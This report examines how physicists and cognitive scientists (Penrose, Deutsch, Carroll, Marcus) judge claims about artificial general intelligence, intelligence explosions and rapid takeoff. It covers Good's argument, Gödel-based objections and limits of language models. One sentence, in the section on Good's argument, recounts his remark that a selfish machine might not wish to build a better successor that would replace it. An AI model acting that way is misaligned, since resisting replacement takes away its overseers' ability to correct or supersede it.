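# Sceptical physicists and cognitive scientists on artificial general intelligence and rapid takeoff

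## The claims in dispute and the scientists who judge them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Since the 1960s some researchers have argued that such a machine would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until human intelligence fell far behind. Many physicists, cognitive scientists and other researchers outside AI doubt some or all of this. A few deny that any computer could think as people do. Others accept that AGI is coming and question only how fast the world would change afterwards.

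### The basic terms

Writers define AGI differently, and a forecast means little until one knows which definition the forecaster is using. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, prefers an economic test. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of his 2024 essay, AGI arrives when AI can do remote jobs completely. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. A system could pass Chalmers's test and still fail as a remote employee, for instance because it forgot last week's instructions.

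Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers describes it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Someone with "short timelines" expects either within a few years.

### Good's argument

The case for an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the argument in only a few sentences. Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain might store meaning, because Good thought that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about human thought.

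I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

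Later philosophers filled in two steps missing from that version. The first explains why the machine should be able to improve on itself, and not only on human work. Chalmers argues that a better designer than people can build something better than anything people could build, including the first machine, since people designed it. The second step is that the process repeats, so the first machine makes a second, the second makes a third, and so on. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left this step implicit.

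Repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. Good's argument also needs the unstated premise that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to get. Suppose a new machine is 10 per cent better at research than its predecessor, but the next improvement is 50 per cent harder to find. Improvements continue, but each takes longer than the last. Chalmers's version of the premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The computer scientist Toby Walsh identified much the same assumption in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), observing that believers usually suppose each generation is better than the last by a constant multiplier.

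Chalmers regards this thesis as the most promising place to attack the argument, and he lists three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain yields a 5 per cent gain in the next generation and then 2.5 per cent, in which case the gains would continue forever but never total more than about 21 per cent. Or intelligence might have little to do with skill at design, so that a cleverer machine need not be better at building machines. Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, over perhaps a hundred steps, if that is enough to reach superintelligence. This much weaker claim still depends on how hard AI research gets as it advances, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

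Good's argument also does not specify how long a round of improvement takes, which could be a week or thirty years. Chalmers gets speed from an extra premise, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, and even then he stipulates only "within decades" for the step from better-than-human AI to superintelligence. He also sets aside what he calls defeaters: disasters, deliberate prevention, or unwillingness to build the next machine. Good (1962) had raised a case of unwillingness in an earlier text, remarking that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace itself.

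### Self-improvement, explosion and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for Good's loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. People define the term differently, so they can disagree about whether it has started even when they agree on the facts. Ord applies it even where humans do almost all of the work or the gains soon taper off. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

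In Ord's sense, the loop is already running. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The loop is incomplete in the stricter sense, because human researchers still controlled the work at Anthropic. Axios found in August that people across the industry still chose the research goals and validated the results.

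The size of AI's contribution is harder to establish than its existence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but conceded that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also redacted parts of METR's report. One of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

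An intelligence explosion is a steep rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Such self-improvement can occur without an explosion. For example, AI might double the pace of research once and then speed it up no further. The term "rapid takeoff" is narrower still and means going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in months or a few years. Aschenbrenner forecast a rapid takeoff, with AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Chalmers allows for an explosion that takes decades, which would not be a rapid takeoff. Much of the older literature uses "the singularity" for all of these ideas, as well as for a literal rise to infinity, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

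### Three kinds of growth

Arguments about explosions are often about the shape of a growth curve. Under steady growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year, so one that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year reaches 200 after ten years. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every year and always takes the same time to double. At 10 per cent a year, 100 grows to about 259 after ten years. Under faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If 100 grows by 10 per cent in the first year, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it passes 6,700 by the end of the tenth year.

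Ord uses that same rising pattern to correct the common mistake of assuming that such growth must head towards infinity at some finite date. Growth that would do so if its equation held for ever is called singular growth, a special case with stricter conditions. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a real quantity to become infinite, since the models are expected to break down first.

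The shape of the growth curve is hard to determine even from the best-known measurement of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a singular curve. But the podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that the doubling time was seven months until mid-2024 and has been about four months since. Shrinking doubling times suggest faster-than-exponential growth, although a single change of pace could equally be a shift from one exponential to a steeper one.

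### What AI can do in December 2026

The leading systems are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then, usually, to reason and act. They can work on their own for hours, writing and running code and correcting their mistakes. According to Wiblin, by July 2026 the best of them often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, around the length at which METR considers its own test unreliable because it lacks harder tasks. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recounts that these systems have found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, and that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Performance is uneven. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can check, and its researchers found that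 AI did worse on messier ones. Wiblin's examples of messy work include a real café and shop run by AI managers that have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and he judges that AI still struggles to run a business.

### Four claims, not one

The view that outside scientists are judging is really a bundle of four claims:

1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI is near.
3. AGI will set off an intelligence explosion.
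4. The explosion will quickly transform science and the economy.

These claims call for different kinds of evidence. Whether AGI is possible is a question about brains, physics and computation. Chalmers' simplest argument that it is possible is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it too. Whether AGI is near depends on trends and on what current systems still lack. Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends on Good's unstated premise. The last claim depends on laboratories, factories, power stations and institutions, since even a superintelligence with a promising drug would have to wait for trial results.

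A person can accept any of these four claims and reject the next, though Aschenbrenner accepts them all. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder expected AI to outsmart people before long and then improve its own algorithms, but denied that an intelligence explosion would follow.

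However, rejecting an early claim does not always refute the later ones. Chalmers observes that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level overall, if it was good enough at building AI. Showing that language models lack common sense, for example, gives a reason to think AGI is some way off, but the same models might still automate enough AI research to speed it up enormously.

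Other writers divide the claims differently. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad includes in the hypothesis a quantity that grows, an acceleration in its growth and a break in human history. Anyone who uses his definition can reject "the singularity" while accepting a great deal of self-improvement. Williams lists imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation, and separates the direction of each from its speed and scale. He thinks the strongest sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. That seems right for objections about energy or slow experiments. It is clearly wrong for the objection that no computer can think, though Williams would not count people who hold that view as responsible sceptics.

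### Who is an outside scientist?

Here, an outside scientist is one whose main work and reputation lie outside AI research. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Williams names as a responsible sceptic, are clear examples. Philosophers such as Chalmers, Ord and Thorstad are not outside scientists, but they have done much of the work of stating the arguments precisely enough to test.

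AI has drawn heavily on physics and cognitive science, so its critics in those fields are not clearly outsiders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a doctorate in physics, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he turned to language models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took his doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Geoffrey Hinton studied experimental psychology as an undergraduate, spent his career on neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. Physicists as a group cannot be described as sceptical, since some of the people most convinced that AGI is near are physicists by training.

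Judged by their main work rather than their degrees, Amodei, Kaplan, Hassabis and Hinton are inside the AI field, and Penrose and Pinker are outside it. Some cases are still unclear. John Hopfield, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, is a physicist whose best-known work is a neural network. Max Tegmark became known for his work in cosmology and later moved his research to AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the most persistent critics of language models, has founded an AI company.

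## Penrose and Deutsch on whether a computer can think

Roger Penrose and David Deutsch, both Oxford physicists, doubt that today's AI is on the way to AGI, but their reasons contradict each other. Penrose, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on black holes, holds that human understanding involves something no computer can do, however fast it runs, so he rejects the possibility of AGI, at least for machines that work by computation. Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks the laws of physics guarantee that a computer could think. He doubts that AGI is near because he thinks nobody knows what kind of program to write.

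### Gödel's theorem

Penrose bases his argument on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated explicitly enough that a machine could check every step. Formal systems and computer programs are interchangeable in his argument because a program can list the theorems of any formal system one after another.

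Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, because F can check proofs by arithmetic. That would contradict G(F), so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F). That is all G(F) states, so G(F) is a true sentence of arithmetic.

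Most of this reasoning can take place inside F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". It cannot prove that F is consistent, because G(F) would then follow in one more step. A person who is sure on other grounds that F is consistent can take that step.

G(F) is equivalent to the claim that a particular computation never stops. Penrose calls claims of this form P-sentences, and much of the later dispute is about them. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A program could test the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, and the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that this program never stops.

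### The argument from mathematical insight

In a review titled *Shadows of the mind* (1995), the philosopher Hilary Putnam traced the idea to John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher who argued in 1961 that Gödel's work rules out a computer simulation of human intelligence. Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In its basic form it runs as follows:

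1. Suppose some formal system F captures every method by which mathematicians can establish truths.
2. Mathematicians can see that their methods are valid, so they know that F is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.
3. A sound system is consistent, so they also know that G(F) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish a truth that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. No formal system, and so no computer program, captures their methods.

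Most critics reject step 2. Mathematicians may well trust their own methods, but to know that F is sound they would also have to see that F contains nothing less reliable than those methods. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which processes a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Nobody could inspect such a simulation and see that it outputs "yes" only for true statements. Penrose had argued that F must consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replied that one can rewrite any such program as axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original brain process. Similarly, engineers can read every number in one of today's neural networks and still be unable to tell whether all its mathematical answers will be right.

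The argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that mathematicians do not use a procedure they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this and does not think it threatens AI. Gödel was also cautious. According to the philosopher Peter Koellner, Gödel called only an either-or statement a "mathematically established fact": either human mathematical ability exceeds that of any machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

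Replying to nine critics in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, Penrose (1996) granted that people might in principle run on a sound program whose soundness they cannot see, but he found this far-fetched. He argued that natural selection could not have produced a program able to settle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, because such questions made no difference to our remote ancestors. He thought it much more likely that selection favoured a general ability to understand. That may be right, but it does little to show that understanding isn't computational, since a general ability could be computational too.

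His other reason applies to machine learning. Even if nobody could understand a robot mathematician's program, its builders would know the procedures that had produced it, such as neural networks and simulated evolution. Penrose thought that one could construct from those procedures a formal system covering the robot's conclusions, and then apply Gödel's theorem to that system. However, knowing how a system was produced does not establish that it is sound. The developers of a language model know its whole training procedure, but this does not assure them that everything it asserts about mathematics is true. Penrose tried to solve this problem by imagining robots that mark some of their conclusions as beyond doubt, with a further procedure for removing mistakes. The argument then depends on how certain a reasoner can be about its own reasoning.

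### Can mathematicians know that they are consistent?

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Penrose considers the central new one. It does not require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician could state it like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all the methods of proof open to me.
2. I trust my methods, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with "I am F" added as an axiom.
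3. Still on this supposition, G(F′) must then be true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which is exactly what F′ contains. F′ should be able to derive it too.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for every other formal system.

Chalmers thought this argument much better than the first and admitted that he saw no conclusive refutation. He eventually located the flaw in step 2's assumption that mathematicians know beyond doubt that they are consistent. He argued that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, an objection he credited to Daryl McCullough, whose own review is *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995).

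Suppose a reasoner knows what she believes and draws the obvious consequences. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". If she believed S, she would believe that she doesn't believe it, but also that she does, because she knows her own beliefs. So if she is consistent, she does not believe S. Now suppose she is also certain that she is consistent. By the same argument, she concludes that she does not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she now believes S and is inconsistent.

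A being with some non-computational insight would run into the same contradiction, so Penrose cannot attribute the contradiction in his own argument to the assumption that the mathematician is a formal system. Chalmers concludes that people may be consistent but cannot know unassailably that they are.

Penrose answered by limiting which sentences the reasoner may judge. He described an imaginary being that asserts only P-sentences and always gets them right. No computer could do this. Such a being could privately trust itself without contradiction, because "I do not believe S" is not a P-sentence, so the being never has to judge it. Penrose pointed out that he had imposed the same limit in the book.

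The reply does answer Chalmers's objection as stated. It shows that a non-computational reasoner could be certain of its own soundness within this limited domain. A computational one could not, because its Gödel sentence is a P-sentence and the same certainty would lead it into contradiction. But to conclude anything about people, Penrose needs them actually to have that certainty, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that they do. A mathematician who is very confident in her methods only because they have worked so far cannot prove G(F′). She can conclude that it is very probably true, but so can a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* makes the corresponding point about Lucas, whose argument fails if nobody can establish that human minds are consistent.

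Mathematicians have sometimes accepted unsound reasoning, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott and other critics argued against Penrose (McDermott 1995, *Penrose is Wrong*). Examples in the dispute include Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, and Gottlob Frege's foundation for set theory, which seemed self-evident to Frege but was inconsistent. Penrose replied that such errors are correctable, and that he was concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He added that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse.

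That last remark overstates what science needs. Science needs reliable mathematics, but nobody has to be infallibly sure of it. Falling back on what mathematicians can do in principle also weakens Penrose's argument, because he wants to draw a conclusion about the physics of actual brains, and actual brains make mistakes. He conceded that it may "seem not unreasonable" for real mathematicians to be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he replied that it would then be a mystery how they approximate such an ideal at all.

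Believers in AI were not the only people who resisted the argument. The logician Solomon Feferman, whom Penrose describes as having a non-computational standpoint of his own, thought Penrose's efforts were largely wasted. In his review, *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), Feferman also pointed out a technical mistake about a stronger kind of consistency. Penrose corrected the mistake in later printings, and it did not affect his main reasoning.

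### A quantum process in the brain

If human insight is not computable, the brain must contain some physical process that no computer can simulate. Known physics has no obvious candidate. In quantum mechanics, particles can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, and a computer can solve the equation for how a superposition changes. A measurement produces a single state, apparently at random. Penrose regards these two parts of the theory as incompatible and expects a deeper theory to replace them.

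His own suggestion involves gravity. In Einstein's theory mass bends space-time, so an object in a superposition of two places is also a superposition of two differently shaped space-times. Penrose argues that this is unstable and that it collapses to one state by itself after a time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is a gravitational energy that measures how far apart the two arrangements of mass are. A larger mass or a larger separation gives a larger E and so a quicker collapse. An electron could stay in superposition more or less indefinitely, and a football hardly at all.

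With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose placed this process in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The protein they are made of, tubulin, can switch between shapes. Penrose and Hameroff propose that when enough tubulin is in superposition, it reaches the threshold for collapse, and the shapes that result alter the strength of many connections between neurons at once. In their proposal, the selection of those shapes is the non-computable part. Penrose acknowledged that nobody has the required theory, and he called his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable "admittedly far from conclusive".

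A superposition is also hard to sustain in a warm, wet brain, because collisions with ions and water molecules tend to destroy it, a process physicists call decoherence. Penrose conceded in 1996 that this was a fundamental difficulty, and that it was harder still to see how a superposition could spread from one neuron to the next. Max Tegmark calculated in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000) that such states would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. Thought happens over roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer than the microtubule state would last by his calculation.

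Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed a disturbance travelling along the microtubule, in a superposition of widely separated positions, whereas Penrose and Hameroff had proposed proteins in a superposition of very slightly different shapes. After they corrected this and some other points, Tegmark's method showed the superposition lasting 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that layers of ions and ordered water around the microtubules might extend this time by a factor of a thousand, bringing it into the timescale of brain activity.

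The first correction seems fair, since a calculation about a different superposition can't show how long this one would last. But the corrected states are still too short-lived, and closing the rest of the gap depends on protective effects that experimenters would have to find in living neurons. Even closing it completely would only show that the brain uses quantum states. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually, so Penrose also needs the missing theory. Chalmers objects separately that if it is puzzling how computation could give rise to conscious experience, it is just as puzzling how quantum events in microtubules could.

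### What would count against Penrose

Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary conversation between a robot mathematician and its maker. In his 1996 reply, Penrose wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could produce that kind of "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". He was wrong about this, since language models now do so routinely, including about Gödel's theorem.

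Penrose also predicted that a computer without genuine understanding would, at least in most cases, "eventually be found out" under sensitive enough questioning. He was replying to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who had observed that everything a person ever says is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose answered that a program working from stored replies would need an exponentially large store to cover all possible follow-up questions. This is true of stored replies, but a language model computes its replies as it goes. The prediction is also hard to falsify, because "eventually" has no deadline and people also show gaps in their understanding under sensitive questioning.

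AI's recent proofs, such as the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams recounts, do not weaken Penrose's Gödel argument. A proof that a computer can check is a derivation in a known formal system, and a computer could in principle find any such derivation by trying them all. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, so it is a suitable statement for testing Penrose's argument, but a proof from familiar axioms does not test it. A better test would be whether a computer could keep finding new axioms that its builders had not supplied and that mathematicians came to recognise as true.

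The proofs do count against Penrose's supporting case, which was that the bottom-up methods of AI, including neural networks, would not yield a machine with real mathematical ability. He drew a similar conclusion from a chess position that a strong program could not handle. Training has now produced systems that do original mathematics. One can still insist that they understand none of it, and Penrose holds that consciousness goes beyond computable physics, as in the 2024 conversation posted as FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* In an interview summarised by TubeGraph, he adds that intelligence requires consciousness and that "artificial cleverness" would be a better name for AI. If consciousness is part of the definition, though, no feat of reasoning could count as evidence of intelligence. A merely clever machine could still do any intellectual task a person can, which is all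 this report means by AGI.

### Deutsch's case that AGI is possible

Deutsch takes the opposite view of physics. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that even a very simple machine can be universal, meaning that it can run any program. In the 1980s Deutsch argued that such a machine, given enough time and memory, can simulate any physical object as accurately as one likes. He concludes that, because the brain is a physical object, some program does everything a brain does, including thinking.

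In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Deutsch wrote that this universality had been a guess until he proved it using the quantum theory of computation. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage and calls it a little arrogant.

Deutsch gives a shorter version of the argument in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview. People can imitate a universal Turing machine by doing mental arithmetic, so they are at least as powerful as one, and they can't be more powerful because no model of computation is. A brain therefore has the same computational power as the hardware that runs a chess engine or a language model, and the difference is in the program.

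Penrose would argue that some physical processes do what no Turing machine can, and Deutsch's proof does assume existing physics. If the theory Penrose thinks is missing were found and turned out to be non-computable, the proof would fail. Deutsch has the stronger position for now, because every well-tested theory supports it. Penrose accepts that nobody could observe non-computability directly, and that the evidence would have to come from testing other aspects of the new theory.

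### Why Deutsch thinks nobody knows how to build it

In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch wrote that the idea that computers could think had split people into two camps, one holding that AGI was impossible and the other that it was imminent. He thought both were mistaken, and that the field had made no progress at all in six decades. In a companion article on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), he added that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. The LessWrong post disputes this, citing the development of networks that reason with probabilities. Deutsch would call that progress in AI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* includes a summary of a talk on AGI, Deutsch and Siskin, which lists among Deutsch's points that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

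He draws this distinction from the philosopher Karl Popper. On Popper's account, scientists guess at explanations of a problem and use criticism and experiment to get rid of the bad guesses, rather than extracting theories from data. In the introduction to Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the editor applies this to machines and says that an AGI would have to be free to make its own conjectures.

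*Creative Blocks* uses an example to show that prediction can depend on explanation. For decades Deutsch saw only calendars on which the year began with "19". A system that simply extended past patterns would have expected this to continue, but Deutsch expected "20" on 1 January 2000 because he knew how calendars work. The example does not show that a system trained to predict will fail to acquire explanations, and a language model handles the calendar correctly.

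Deutsch thinks AGI is hard to program because nobody can specify the creation of explanations in advance. A programmer can define correct addition and test for it. In the Sana interview, Deutsch calls his own mental arithmetic "mindless" for this reason and contrasts it with gardening, where the gardener keeps revising her idea of what the garden should be. Nobody can specify a new explanation as a program's correct output without already having the explanation. So the builders of an AGI would first need a theory of how people create explanations, from which they could tell which programs do it. Asked what the first sign of AGI would be, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine.

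This is the weakest part of Deutsch's case. A developer can reward a program for any proof that passes a check, without knowing beforehand what the proof will be, so training doesn't require a specified output. Evolution also produced human beings without a theory of anything. Deutsch's own account of how that happened weakens his case further. He suggests that creativity evolved because it let early humans work out what other people were doing and why, which they needed to know to copy complicated behaviour, and that people regularly used it to invent things only much later. If natural selection for imitation could produce a general ability to explain, it is not obvious why training a network to imitate human writing could never do so.

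Deutsch told Sana that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and that they are going in "a great direction", though almost the opposite of the direction of AGI.

Deutsch also doubts that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion. He argues that an AGI would be a person, with rights and property, so society could not simply run a billion copies of it as if it were a word processor. He also thinks the copies would not be worth much. By the economic law of comparative advantage, people are valuable because they differ, and a billion copies of Deutsch would all want the same job. Faster hardware would speed up an AGI's thinking, but humans can use faster hardware too.

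The point about copies is mistaken because low pay for each worker does not imply low total output. A billion identical physicists competing for the same post might be badly paid, but they would get through a great many of the open problems of physics if they divided them among themselves. The point about hardware works only if a faster computer speeds up its human user as much as it speeds up a mind running on it, and a faster computer does not make a human think faster. The remaining point concerns the rights of AGIs, which might well slow things down, but only if governments recognised them.

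### Altman's question

On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that he had named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book, and that his host surprised him by putting Deutsch on a live link from Oxford. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced by a future model, "GPT-8", that had worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. The model would also be able to tell the story of how it had done so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen that one. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes the question at length.

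"I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. That objection would matter on most definitions of AGI, but it matters less on Deutsch's, because he does not measure generality by the number of skills. He thinks that anything able to create one deep explanation can in principle create any other.

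This answer does not fit well with what he told Sana. If only a theory of intelligence can identify an AGI, a machine's success in physics should prove nothing, however impressive its story. By agreeing to Altman's test, Deutsch accepted that a machine could show itself to be an AGI before anyone understood how it worked. A machine that passed would also refute his claim that nobody can build an AGI without the theory. To his credit, this makes his position more open to evidence than Penrose's.

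Deutsch emphasised the story in a later comment, which appears in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He wrote that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", which is different from turning a prompt into an output.

By that standard Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis falls short. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and mathematicians had long agreed on its importance and on what would count as a solution. The work was closer to Deutsch's mental arithmetic than to his gardening, because the objective was fixed before it began. Yet finding a long proof involves guessing at intermediate ideas and discarding the ones that fail, which is how Popper and Deutsch describe the growth of knowledge. Deutsch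 could reply that a machine can do this within a fixed problem and still be unable to find a problem worth solving. That is a much narrower gap than the one he described in 2012, and developers can test for it by letting a model choose its own problem. The result will be hard to judge, because a model trained on scientists' writings can produce a plausible account of its choice whether or not that account is true.

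## What language models are said to lack

Many sceptics argue, without relying on Penrose's physics or Deutsch's theory of knowledge, that the way developers build language models leaves out something people have. The physicist Sean Carroll made this case in a November 2023 episode of his podcast *Mindscape*. Carroll (2023) accepts that AGI is possible, because he sees no reason in principle why a computer could not reproduce human reasoning or consciousness. But he thought that people who believed it was near were "extremely wrong", because they knew a great deal about computers and much less about general intelligence.

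Gary Marcus reached the same conclusion in a lecture at the Royal Society in London on 2 October 2025. In *The Grand AGI Delusion*, a note on the lecture, he called it a huge mistake to reshape the world on the premise that AGI is close.

Critics variously say that language models lack a model of the world, reliable reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the ability to learn from few examples, the ability to keep learning after training, and goals of their own. One group of researchers has offered a mathematical proof that no machine could learn to behave like a person in a feasible amount of time.

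### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, start out random, so the network's first output is nonsense. During training, a program takes a passage of text, hides the next word, and compares the network's prediction with it. The program then changes the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. Developers repeat this over nearly all the text they can get, which Carroll says is roughly every sentence ever written.

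A second stage of training changes how the model uses what it has learned. People or automatic checks score its answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers that score well more likely. In 2023 this stage mostly made chatbots helpful and polite. Developers now also use it to train models on long problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

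A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. A user's questions and documents go into the context, the text the model processes to produce its next word, and have no lasting effect on the network.

### A model of the world

Carroll uses "a model of the world" to mean some part of the network that corresponds to how things are, such as space having three dimensions. Developers optimise a language model to produce plausible sentences, and he thinks it would be remarkable if the network had built a model of the world without being trained to. Fluent answers are not evidence that it has, because the training selects for fluency. Marcus made a similar point in a conversation published by the World Science Festival, saying that the models build an approximation of how people use words.

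This argument is weaker than it looks, because predicting the next line of a chess commentary is easier for a system that keeps track of where the pieces are, and training strengthens whatever improves prediction. Carroll grants that a network could have learned to do this, so the question is whether there is evidence that one has.

He looked for evidence by asking questions that familiar patterns of words would lead a model to answer wrongly. He asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself if he picked up, with bare hands, a cast-iron skillet he had used the day before to bake a pizza at 500 degrees Fahrenheit. It warned him of severe burns. He also asked GPT-4 who would win at chess on a board whose opposite edges join, so that a piece can move off one side and onto the other. The two kings start on adjacent squares on such a board, so White can take Black's king on the first move. GPT-4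 wrote at length about altered strategies and concluded that the outcome would probably depend on the players' adaptability.

A third question was less successful because its wording allowed 1 as a factor, as Carroll himself noticed. He asked whether the product of two integers becomes more likely to be prime as the numbers grow. GPT-4 answered that it becomes less likely, and Carroll counted this as a mistake because the product of two integers greater than 1 is never prime. If 1 is allowed, however, GPT-4's answer is right, because products such as 1 × 7 are prime and such cases get rarer as the numbers grow. GPT-4 did make an error in its summary. After correctly stating that the product of two integers greater than 1 cannot be prime, it said that such a product becomes less likely to be prime as the integers grow.

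These were single questions with single answers, and Carroll did not present them as proof. They also no longer work as a test, because the answers have been online since 2023 and a new model could simply reproduce them from its training data.

A better test needs unpublished problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People could solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

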